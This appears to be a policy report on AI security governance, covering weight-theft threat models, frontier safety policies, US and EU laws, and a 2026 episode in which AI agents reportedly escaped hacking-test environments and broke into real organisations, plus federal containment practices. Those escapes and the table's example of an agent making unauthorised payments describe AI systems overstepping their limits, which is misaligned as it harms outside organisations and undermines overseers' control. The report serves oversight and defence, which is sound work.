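A policy on a website doesn't prove that anyone reads the reports. Neve and Rogers found that Casio had set the permissions on its new form incorrectly, so outsiders couldn't open it. Hoover responded to the law by blocking new users from one of its apps. In 2025 Panesar and colleagues found that the exercise equipment company Peloton had answered only 11% of reports within the times its reporting platform recommends. They also found that new policies were often missing from the usual places on makers' websites. Some were in legal sections, and others could be found only through a search engine.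 The surveys support the claim that the law led some companies to publish a policy, but they can't show how many flaws those companies fixed. They also can't show what share of makers broke the law, because the global sample includes makers that may not sell in Britain.

There is much less evidence about the Chinese pass marks. Translators of the final text from the Standardization Administration of China say in a note that it is unclear how far officials can enforce the stricter measures when Chinese companies compete so hard and release models so quickly. Checking is a common weakness elsewhere too. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assessed 24 countries using public information up to August 2026 and found that most had made more progress in setting up institutions than in evaluating AI systems or verifying compliance.

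### Scoring the guidance itself

Another approach is to look for gaps in the documents. For *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (2025), five researchers read three voluntary texts line by line: NIST's AI Risk ManagementFramework, the EU's ALTAI checklist for trustworthy AI, and a risk toolkit from the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator. They recorded every passage that could weaken security if an organisation followed it as written, and four industry experts reviewed the results.

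The researchers listed 136 concerns. By their count, NIST's framework leaves 69.23% of the identified risks unaddressed, and the ICO toolkit leaves 80% of its high-risk concerns unresolved. They attribute much of this to missing steps and instructions that lack detail. For example, an organisation might read that it should manage supplier risks but find no instructions for checking a model it has downloaded.

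The list is more useful than the percentages. The researchers rated each concern from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to cause trouble and from 1 to 4 for how bad the result would be, then combined the two into a score. These ratings are opinions, not rates from real incidents, so two decimal places overstate their precision. Where one passage raised several problems, the researchers recorded each separately, so dividing them differently would change the totals. The researchers agreed closely about which passages were a concern, but people with similar training can make the same mistake.

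The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the documents. The researchers acknowledge that the ICO toolkit and ALTAI exist to protect people's rights and promote trustworthy AI, but organisations have used them as security guides. The audit did not examine any organisation's systems, so it can't show whether those that follow the three texts suffer more successful attacks than others. But it gives drafters a list of passages to fix before a legislature or regulator makes any of the texts binding.

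## How did AI companies' safety policies become legal duties?

The first binding rules on frontier models drew on AI companies' own safety policies, with little involvement from standards bodies. Companies began publishing these policies in 2023, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised governments that they would each publish one. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, and laws that California and New York enacted in 2025 turned much of the policies' content into legal duties. Protecting model weights, for example, began as a research topic and is now part of duties that carry fines.

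### What would it take to keep the weights safe?

Someone who steals a frontier model's weights gets the model for a tiny fraction of what it cost to build. The American research organisation RAND (2024) cites estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief could run such a model for less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words), and the developer could not monitor or restrict that use.

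Weights are also easier to guard than a company's other secrets. The files are terabytes in size, so security staff have some chance of noticing if someone transfers a copy out, whereas an engineer can memorise a model's design.

RAND lists 38 attack routes in nine categories. Some are ordinary, such as guessing passwords or exploiting outdated software. Others include bribing staff, planting a candidate in a job interview, tampering with a supplier's equipment and breaking in with weapons. A $180 USB cable could give an attacker full remote control of a device. Most of the routes had already worked against some organisation, though not necessarily an AI company.

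The list also includes distillation, which three American agencies accused Chinese companies of in September 2026. IAPS's *Scaling Securely* describes a bill in Congress, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026, as part of the government's response to distillation.

To decide how much protection is enough, RAND sorted attackers into five groups by their skill and resources, and defined a security level for each:

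| Security level | Attackers that it should stop |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

RAND interviewed 32 specialists from government, AI companies and the security industry. Those who commented on a route scored from 1 to 5 how likely each group of attackers was to succeed with it against an average technology company. RAND then put each countermeasure in the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1. Suppose the specialists gave criminals a 1 for eavesdropping on signals that leak from a computer, and leading state agencies a 3. Shielding against it would then belong at level 4. Eight of the 38 routes were out of reach for the first three groups but feasible for at least one of the other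 two.

The specialists agreed fairly well about ordinary hacking, but much less about physical intrusion and the abilities of states. Public cases can't settle those disagreements, because many state operations never become public. The lower levels are therefore better supported than level 5. SecurityWeek also noted in 2024 that, according to the report, current methods would probably not secure future models that have to interact with the internet.

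Companies and governments began using RAND's levels because they needed a common way to describe security, although the levels are not a formal standard. In July 2026, RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* applied the same method to the techniques that make models better and listed 44 attack routes. It describes what each level would require but does not recommend which one companies should choose.

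### If the model is dangerous, lock it up

In September 2023, Anthropic published the first company policy that tied safeguards to what a model can do, and OpenAI followed in December. Each policy sets out dangerous capabilities to test for, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and the safeguards the company will add if a model gets close to having them. These safeguards usually include stronger protection of the model's weights, because anyone who stole them could remove the model's refusals.

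In at least two cases, companies have acted on these policies without waiting for proof that anyone had misused the model. In May 2025 Anthropic announced that it couldn't rule out its latest Claude model helping people develop biological weapons, and activated stricter protections. Google tightened its security after finding that a Gemini model was approaching the company's threshold for helping with damaging cyberattacks. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) cites both cases.

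The Seoul commitments spread this approach. Signatories promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, to explain how they would stay below them, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't. They also promised to invest in protecting unreleased weights from outsiders and their own staff. Four more companies joined later, and by August 2025 twelve companies had published a policy, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

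The policies are hard to compare, and a customer who read two of them might be unable to tell which company guarded its model weights better. Mitch and colleagues report that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft together drew on at least six security documents, including RAND's security levels, a NIST catalogue of controls and ISO/IEC 42001. The companies also differed in how they tested for dangerous capabilities and in which results would trigger more security.

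### The borrowed rules, side by side

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the state bills closest to industry practice became law while the most demanding ones failed. In 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down.

The EU imposed similar requirements by a different legal route. The AI Act gives providers of the most capable general-purpose models four extra duties: to evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. A code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, sets out these duties in more detail. Companies may sign the code and use it to show compliance, but those that don't sign, such as Meta, still have the duties. Unlike following a harmonised standard cited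 in the EU's Official Journal, following the code does not create a legal presumption of conformity with the Act.

The table compares the EU's rules with California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, signed that December and amended in 2026. "Operations" are the arithmetic steps used to train a model.

| | EU: AI Act and code | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
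| Who has the main duties | Providers of models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, or that the Commission designates | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with yearly revenue above $500 million | The same thresholds as California |
| Weight security | Set a security goal that covers outside attackers and insiders, and meet it | Publish and follow a policy on securing unreleased weights | Publish and follow a safety policy that covers security |
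| Risk assessment | Assess each model before release, normally with outside evaluators | Assess catastrophic risks and disclose any use of outside evaluators | Much the same as California |
| Harms in view | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, large-scale manipulation | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | The same scale as California |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger |
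| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Start | Duties in August 2025, fines in August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

Under SB 53, a large developer must write a safety framework, publish it and comply with it. If it promises to keep unreleased weights on an isolated network and then leaves a copy on an ordinary server, California's attorney general can sue. Before the law took effect in 2026, the company would have broken only a public promise. But the law sets no minimum level of security, so a company can limit its obligations by promising less.

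The EU code goes further towards a common minimum. Drafts from early 2025 named RAND's level 3 as the goal for securing weights. The final text doesn't mention RAND but keeps a similar goal, requiring signatories to plan for insiders and for non-state attackers from outside. It exempts models less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download, since a thief would gain little by stealing them.

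The rules differ most over thefts that have not yet hurt anyone. If an intruder copies an unreleased model's weights, a signatory of the EU code must report the theft within five days of discovering it, because the code counts it as a serious cybersecurity breach. In California, the reporting category for stolen weights covers only thefts that result in death or injury. By the time someone is hurt, the thief may have had the model for months, and officials would have lost their best chance to warn likely victims.

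The penalties also differ greatly. A company with a worldwide turnover of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million in the EU, but at most $1 million per violation in California. The bad publicity from a California lawsuit would probably matter more to a company of that size than the California fine.

### Which models do the thresholds catch?

CSIS cites a May 2026 count by the research group Epoch AI that lists three models above 10²⁶ operations (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and about 15 between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. The EU's threshold covers all of them, but the American threshold covers only the first three. Anthropic's Mythos, whose ability to find software flaws had alarmed the White House a month earlier, is not one of the three. Companies seldom publish how much computing they used, so the list relies on estimates and may be wrong about individual models.

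Training also becomes more efficient, so a model below a fixed threshold can be as capable as an older one above it. The EU can designate such a model directly. An early version of SB 53 would have let California's attorney general propose adding smaller developers, subject to the legislature's approval, but the final version omitted that provision.

IAPS notes that companies use their most capable models internally for weeks before releasing them. During that time, the weights are valuable to a thief and outsiders know little about the model. IAPS has proposed a single format for reporting the risks of internal use that would satisfy SB 53, RAISE and the EU code.

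### What can the EU enforce now?

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but for the first year the Commission couldn't fine anyone for breaching them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself, order providers to reduce risks, restrict or recall models, and impose fines. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Postponing the Act's high-risk duties did not change these dates.

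The Commission enforces the Act's four broadly worded duties, not the code itself. For example, *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, by the legal research institute LawAI, argues that the scope of the duty to report serious incidents depends on one unclear definition. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software, and has not disclosed whether it told the EU's AI Office about a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. LawAI wants officials to interpret the duty according to its purpose, which is to keep regulators informed.

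Risk assessment has the same weakness, because the code asks signatories to use "state of the art" methods for modelling risk but doesn't define them. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) found no consensus on what the state of the art is. Nuclear engineers can list the ways a pump might fail and estimate how often each one happens, but nobody can draw up a comparable list for a model that millions of people use for different purposes. Officials would therefore struggle to prove that a company had underestimated the risk of theft.

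### A voluntary framework as a legal defence

American states have also given legal weight to the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework that NIST published in January 2023. Its four functions are assigning responsibility for risks (Govern), identifying them in context (Map), assessing them (Measure) and deciding what to do about them (Manage).

Texas uses the framework in an AI law that took effect on 1 January 2026 and is still in force. The law bans certain uses of AI, such as systems built to encourage self-harm or to discriminate unlawfully. A company that discovers its own violation through an internal review has a defence if it substantially complies with NIST's version of the framework for generative AI, or with another recognised framework.

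Colorado's 2024 law offered a similar defence to companies that found and corrected a violation while following NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001. The law covered AI used in decisions such as hiring and lending. Legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026, then replaced it with a narrower law in May, before any company could use the defence.

Both laws show how a legislature can reward good practice without writing technical rules of its own, though neither was about stolen weights. Compliance is hard to judge because the framework describes aims and leaves the methods open. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman et al., 2025) is a long guide to applying the framework to general-purpose models. Its minimum steps include setting limits on unacceptable risk and using red teams to look for dangerous capabilities,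 and it covers the protection of weights under the framework's Measure function. A company could cite the guide in court, but a judge would not have to accept it as the test of compliance.

On 9 December 2026 NIST (2026) released a draft of the successor, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, for public comment. The draft keeps the four functions but replaces "AI" with "SI", as NIST's November taxonomy did. The new name could cause a small legal problem in Texas, where the law refers to the latest version of a document with "Artificial Intelligence" in its title. A company that follows the new framework could probably rely on the law's alternative, another recognised framework.

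NIST guidance can become a benchmark in court even where no statute mentions it. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* raises this possibility for another draft, on cybersecurity for AI. The campaign group ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that a company that follows a future federal regime should still be liable under state law if it causes harm. That would preserve an incentive to fix dangers that the official rules had missed.

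### Should the law copy what companies already do?

Legislators know that at least some companies can comply with rules based on industry practice, because several have already written the policies, run the tests and tightened security when test results warranted it. Such rules also meet less resistance. OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* treats SB 53, RAISE and a similar Illinois law, SB 315, as building blocks for national rules.

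A legal duty that binds all developers can also reduce the disadvantage that careful companies face against less careful competitors. Mitch and colleagues point out that a developer may hold back on security if it believes its competitors aren't paying for it, since the work costs money and slows research.

The main objection is that companies set their own requirements and can weaken them. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its stricter protections shortly before activating them. The revised policy no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, a group that includes employees with access to the systems that handle model weights. The company had also pledged to pause training if its safeguards fell behind, but in February 2026 it replaced that pledge with a weaker, conditional one. OpenAI's April 2025 policy allows the company to relax its requirements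 if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

The first of these changes has some justification, because stopping a determined employee who needs the weights for their job is very hard, and a policy is more honest if it promises only what the company can deliver. But RAND's specialists agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk. The timing also meant that Anthropic met its standard partly because it had changed it.

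SB 53 would allow a change like this. A developer that makes a material change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons, and then has to comply only with the new version. The EU code offers more protection, because a signatory can rewrite its own policy but can't remove insiders from the code's list of threats.

Companies also fall short of their written promises. CSIS cites a 2025 index by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, in which only three of seven companies reported substantial testing for capabilities linked to large-scale harm, such as bioterrorism. Another group graded companies on the Seoul commitments and gave only Anthropic better than a C. These grades partly reflect how much each company publishes, so a secretive company with good security would score badly.

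A law that copies industry practice could also copy its flaws. Ziosi and colleagues find that frontier developers' practices often conflict with established risk management, and that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

Legislators have gone beyond what companies offered. Anthropic proposed its own model law in 2025, and CSIS was surprised that it was the only text in the comparison without measures to protect model weights. Illinois went beyond industry practice by requiring outside evaluation. California added a similar duty to SB 53 during drafting but later removed it. Outside evaluation is the most useful addition because it tests whether a company has kept its promises, and the company cannot weaken it by editing its own policy.

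### Four ways to govern security

Mitch and colleagues looked at how the United States enforces security in other industries, including nuclear power, chemicals, health care and payment cards, and interviewed 17 people from government, AI companies and the security industry. They found that security regimes work best with four things in place: a capable body in charge, clear requirements, a way to verify compliance, and penalties. They then compared four models for frontier AI:

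| Model | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on companies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Government sets and enforces standards for high-risk developers | High | High | High |
| Government buys only from developers that it has authorised | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| An industry body certifies its members | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
| Companies regulate themselves, with government help | Low | Low | Low |

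The ratings are judgements based on other industries, where engineers often understood the danger better. They are most useful for showing each model's trade-offs. A purchasing rule, for example, doesn't affect a developer that doesn't want government contracts, and strict terms could discourage others from bidding.

SB 53 and RAISE don't fit neatly into any row, because they have the penalties of the first model but let the company write most of the requirements, as in the fourth. Their verification is also weak, since neither requires outside evaluation. Requiring it, as Illinois has done, would move them closer to the first model without making legislators choose a technical standard.

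At the federal level, the United States remains close to the fourth model. An executive order of June 2026 created only a voluntary system for giving the government early access to AI models. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) suggests that decision-makers may do well to focus on promising measures that don't need the federal government. It also recommends legal protection for researchers who look for flaws.

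Federal involvement matters most for attacks by foreign states. Neither the EU code nor the two state laws set a fixed requirement to withstand RAND's fifth group of attackers, and a company would struggle to meet one alone. Mitch and colleagues suggest that the government could share intelligence about such attackers, imitate their attacks to test companies' defences, and help vet staff who handle the weights. The government could start all of this before Congress agrees on a law.

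## What happens when an incident or a new capability forces the pace?

Britain's device code took five and a half years to produce legal duties, and the first AI Act standard took more than three years to reach the Official Journal. Governments responded much faster to two events in 2026, but neither response imposed a binding rule on AI companies. In April, an Anthropic model proved so good at finding software vulnerabilities that a US administration opposed to AI regulation issued an executive order within two months. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems, and in October US agencies published guidance on such incidents.

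### From Mythos to the White House

Anthropic announced in April that Claude Mythos Preview could exploit vulnerabilities in major operating systems and applications on its own. The company shared the model with 50 organisations, which used it to find and patch flaws, according to *US to evaluate upcoming models*. When Anthropic planned to add another 70, the White House objected, citing national security and doubts about whether the company had enough computing power to also serve the government.

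The order in which people get such a model matters. A hospital that has it a month before the public can patch flaws that attackers haven't found. If everyone gets it on the same day, the hospital has to patch its flaws while attackers are looking for them, and attackers need to find only one that it has missed.

In late April, the Office of the National Cyber Director held two meetings with companies and trade groups about Mythos and similar models. It was also considering a plan for the Pentagon to lead safety tests of AI used by federal, state and local governments, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reports that other officials wanted the government to see new models first but have no power to block their release. On 5 May, the Commerce Department announced agreements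 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes this as a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation first.

### How the order shrank

President Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May but postponed it that day, saying it could get in the way of America's lead over China. The administration had reportedly considered mandatory reviews and then dropped the idea, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). Trump signed a narrower version in private on 2 June.

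Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* credits much of the order's narrowing to David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, who was by then an outside adviser. He won a shorter period for government testing, kept the scheme voluntary and limited it to advanced models. He and a National Economic Council official also pushed for a sentence ruling out compulsory licences. This account relies on unnamed sources, but it fits the text Trump signed.

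Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, a summary from the law firm Skadden, set out how the review should work:

1. Within 60 days, several agencies develop a classified set of tests for hacking ability and decide what result makes a model a "covered frontier model".
2. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models meet that threshold.
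3. The developer of a covered model may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it more widely.
4. The developer then releases the model to "trusted partners", chosen together with the government, before the general public gets it.

The order also directed the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse with industry to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. It directed the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Its compulsory parts apply to the government. For example, it directed the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to issue binding directives on defending civilian federal systems.

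The order expressly rules out using it to create any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models. Suppose two companies each finish a model on 1 September that is as good as Mythos at finding flaws. One offers its model to the government, waits the full 30 days, gives trusted partners two weeks of access, and releases it to the public in mid-October. The other declines the review and can release its model on 2 September. Levi and colleagues expect companies that decline to be at a disadvantage in seeking government contracts or trusted-partner status, but the order contains no penalty for declining.

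### A framework that outsiders can't read

On 3 August a White House official said the framework was complete, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The next day, officials presented it to AI companies, and several sources described parts of it to reporters. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define "state of the art". Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026) reports that it leaves out open-weight models, which anyone can download, although officials told the industry they were considering adding them.

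The White House decided not to publish the framework. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports that the public and much of the industry didn't know the thresholds, the models covered or the list of trusted partners. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reports that firms that didn't attend the briefing might stay out of the review because they knew too little about it. It also quotes Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that usually favours light regulation, who called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime".

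Little more had come out by the end of the autumn:

- In June, officials told CAISI, the testing centre in NIST, to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.
- On 10 September the framework was still unpublished, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports.
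- Later that month, the government gave the non-profit Protect Democracy 132 pages in response to a freedom of information lawsuit. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found almost everything of substance blacked out.
- Around the start of November, the administration declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

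The government has a reasonable case for keeping the tests secret. A company that knew the questions could train its model to do badly on them, and a published list of dangerous hacking tasks might help attackers. Those reasons don't apply to the definition of a covered model or to how officials choose trusted partners. The framework is written down, but only the government and the participating companies can check whether anyone is following it. A company that lost a contract for declining the review would struggle to show that officials had broken their own rules.

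### Europe's plan of July

The EU already had a law on frontier models, but its companies and governments depended on American developers for access to Mythos. On 7 July the Commission presented its *EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence*, which aims for safe use of advanced AI, stronger cybersecurity and more European capability. Under the plan, the Commission will build up its capacity to evaluate models before they go on the EU market. It will also work with ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, on a blueprint for secure access to advanced models, and set up a platform where hospitals, banks and energy companies can test AI tools safely.

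The plan creates no new duties. It asks member states to implement existing EU cybersecurity laws and encourages organisations to use AI, including open-source models, to find flaws in their own systems. Euronews' *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (2026) describes the plan as mostly recommendations and reliant on negotiated access to American models. A European hospital's chance to patch early therefore still depended on decisions by American AI companies and the US government.

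### Agents break into other organisations

Two weeks later, attention shifted from how models could help attackers to how models behaved during tests. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, and Anthropic then reported three more, all of which occurred during tests of hacking skills.

Google, Meta and other companies also reported that models had escaped test environments and broken into real organisations or websites. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, reports that many of the companies' researchers thought hundreds or thousands of similar escapes might have happened over the summer. This guess about undetected events is better evidence of poor monitoring than of how often models escape.

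### The ten practices of October

On 16 October NIST, NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. The practices follow the stages of an incident:

- **Prepare:** design technical controls (1), and get the organisation and its staff ready to respond (2).
- **Detect:** monitor for unexpected activity (3), and check and protect the monitoring systems (4).
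- **Respond:** collect and analyse evidence (5), and shut down unwanted activity (6).
- **Recover:** verify and strengthen containment before restarting the agent (7).
- **Report:** coordinate with those affected (8), notify the government (9) and share information publicly (10).

The advice on technical controls is that a laboratory should give an agent only the access its task requires and let it connect only to approved addresses, through a gateway that staff monitor. The laboratory should run tests on computers it discards afterwards and have a quick way to stop the agent. It should also assume that agents will frequently find and exploit mistakes in its set-up, and ensure that one wrong setting isn't enough to let an agent out.

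The agencies also recommend outside auditors, and warn laboratories against using AI to attack their controls when an action outside the test's scope could harm critical systems. According to Johnson, they caution against relying only on AI to monitor AI. The president of the testing organisation METR had told Congress that this was close to standard practice because of the volume of data. The agencies want executives to help decide whether to pause or restart a project. Johnson calls the document the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing test environments.

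The document's central term is "SI control incident", with "SI" again used in place of "AI". Such an incident occurs when an agent takes significant, uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures, written or unwritten. A near-miss is an event that fell short of an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

| Event | Control incident? | Reason |
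| --- | --- | --- |
| During a hacking test, an agent breaks into a real company's server instead of the simulated one | Yes | Nobody told it to attack that company, and it went outside the test |
| The agent tries to reach the server, but a gateway blocks it | Near-miss | The control worked, but a break-in was foreseeable |
| An agent rents extra computers with the company's card to finish a calculation sooner | Yes, if the spending is significant | It made a payment without permission, though it broke into nothing |
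| Hidden text in an email makes an agent send out private files | No | An attacker instructed it |

The agencies call an event a control incident when the AI system is the source of the trouble, and a cybersecurity incident when a system or its data is the target. The first event in the table is both, the third is only a control incident, and the fourth is only a cybersecurity incident. A company that kept a single log for both would need to record the source and the target separately, or its figures would mix hijacked agents with agents that misbehaved on their own.

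The definition has no criteria for what counts as "significant". The agencies ask each organisation to set its own severity scores and leave a common scale to future work. If one laboratory reports every blocked connection and another reports only break-ins, the first will look more dangerous even if its controls are better.

### Brussels asks questions

The Commission could do more than advise because it had held enforcement powers over general-purpose models since 2 August. OpenAI and Anthropic first handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), which draws on a Euronews report. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) calls the cases the first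 test of enforcement.

In October Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world, but she did not name the companies in public. The requests covered external evaluation and monitoring of use, as well as security, including whether models run in environments they can't break out of. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

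On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or be delayed until January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who would confirm only that the Commission was assessing the replies. As of early December, nobody had formally accused either company of breaking the Act.

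### Does the AI Act cover a test that went wrong?

Article 2(8) of the Act excludes research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market, though it does not exclude testing in real-world conditions. The intrusions happened during tests, and lawyers cited by Constantin argue that the exclusion puts the laboratories' testing outside the Act.

People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Act gives this view some support, because Article 55 requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce risks that may come from developing a model, as well as from selling or using it. That duty would have little effect if everything before the sale were exempt.

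The exception for real-world conditions gives the Commission a weaker argument. It most naturally describes a planned trial outside the laboratory, such as a company testing a recruitment tool on real applicants. The test in which OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face was supposed to stay inside a closed environment. A court might accept that it became a real-world test when the models got out, but it would have to read the exception more broadly than its wording naturally suggests.

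Release dates could settle part of the dispute. The exemption ends when a model goes on the market, so a company would find it harder to rely on when testing a model that Europeans could already buy. A broad reading would exempt some of the riskiest work. Hale (2026), in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*, notes that the American practices are meant especially for unreleased models and versions with reduced safeguards. But companies find dangerous abilities by testing for them, and under a narrow reading some might test less for fear of fines.

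### Kingdon's theory

The political scientist John Kingdon tried to explain why governments ignore an issue for years and then act within weeks. For *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), Kingdon interviewed people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington. Kingdon concluded that policy changes when three things that usually develop separately come together:

- **A recognised problem.** Governments live with many bad conditions. They start to treat one as a problem when figures get worse, a disaster draws attention or an existing programme visibly fails.
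- **A ready proposal.** Specialists draft and revise ideas for years, whether or not any politician is interested. The ideas that survive tend to look workable, affordable and acceptable.
- **Political will.** This depends on elections, public mood and pressure from organised interests.

Kingdon called the moment when a recognized problem, an available proposal and favorable politics coincide a policy window. Windows close quickly, so people already promoting a proposal hurry to present it as the answer to whatever problem has just caught politicians' attention.

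The theory is hard to refute, because a historian can find a problem, a proposal and some political will behind almost any law. But it implies two things that are easier to check against the record. The main proposals should predate the event, and the outcome should depend on both how serious the problem is and what politicians will accept.

### What was already waiting?

Several proposals for reviewing models predate Mythos. In 2023 the Biden White House obtained voluntary promises from leading developers to test models before release, and Levi and colleagues see the 2026 framework as a continuation of that approach. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to make Energy Department reviews compulsory. Hawley welcomed the June order but told Roll Call that reporting and monitoring should be mandatory.

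There was also a plan for agent incidents. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for AI to become part of existing incident response. Raunak and Cihon quoted that passage in *AI Incident Management* (2026) at a NIST workshop on 14 May, two months before OpenAI's disclosure. More than 400 people took part, according to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, had already published its own guide, *AI Incident Response* (2026), with response plans, staff roles and playbooks.

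| Waiting proposal | Date | What happened to it after the event |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Voluntary testing before release | 2023 | Returned in the June order, with a focus on hacking |
| Compulsory federal reviews (Hawley and Blumenthal) | September 2025 | Left out of the order |
| Federal guidance on AI incidents | July 2025 | Agencies published the ten practices in October 2026 |
| EU duties and enforcement powers for frontier models | 2024 | The AI Office used them to question OpenAI and Anthropic |

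The Mythos case fits Kingdon's account well. Mythos gave officials a problem they could no longer dismiss, and the companies already knew of a proposal for voluntary testing. There was not enough political support to make testing compulsory, and the 21 May postponement suggests that even the voluntary version nearly failed. In those weeks, officials mostly added the means of carrying it out: a classified benchmark, a threshold and a leading role for the NSA.

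The October practices also fit the pattern, and their references show that much of the content was old. Of the ten recommendations in the first practice, eight cite a control in NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework and a ninth cites NIST's guide to incident response. The tenth, which cites neither, is to tell agents clearly what their task is and what they may not do.

The July incidents changed what NIST worked on first. The May workshop had covered attacks on AI systems, misuse, malfunctions and unintended actions, but the October document deals only with agents that act without instruction, mainly during training and testing. NIST published its report on the workshop on 2 November, more than two weeks after the October document.

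Kingdon's theory explains the Commission's response less well. The AI Office needed no new proposal or vote, because legislators had settled its powers in 2024 and those powers happened to take effect days after Anthropic's disclosure.

Washington may still have a chance to act. A bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act, would put oversight of frontier AI under a civilian-led federal framework. Nolan reports that its co-sponsor Lori Trahan argued in August that such decisions should be made where people can question them. In September, OpenAI backed a measure to require outside reviews of AI models (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and Uuk cites voter surveys that attribute part of that result to worries about AI and data centres.

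### Do rules made after a shock fit only the last incident?

Critics of rules made in a hurry argue that drafters prepare for a repeat of the event they have just seen. The June order is good evidence for this. Its benchmark measures hacking ability because Mythos was good at hacking, so the ability to help someone make a biological weapon would not bring a model under the order. Its review comes shortly before release, and the offer of a 30-day preview does nothing to secure a company's test environment. Seven weeks after Trump signed the order, OpenAI disclosed an intrusion that had happened during testing. AI Now Institute's *The new secret White House AI rulebook* makes a similar complaint about the August framework, which, judging by the leaked details, seems to leave many core AI safety concerns unaddressed.

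The October practices show the same tendency, though less strongly. One of their examples of a control incident is an agent that exploits a misconfiguration caused by human error, which is close to Anthropic's account of its own intrusions. But the agencies also mention unauthorised payments and the movement of physical equipment, which were not in the July disclosures. The definition leaves out prompt injection, which is a more serious gap.

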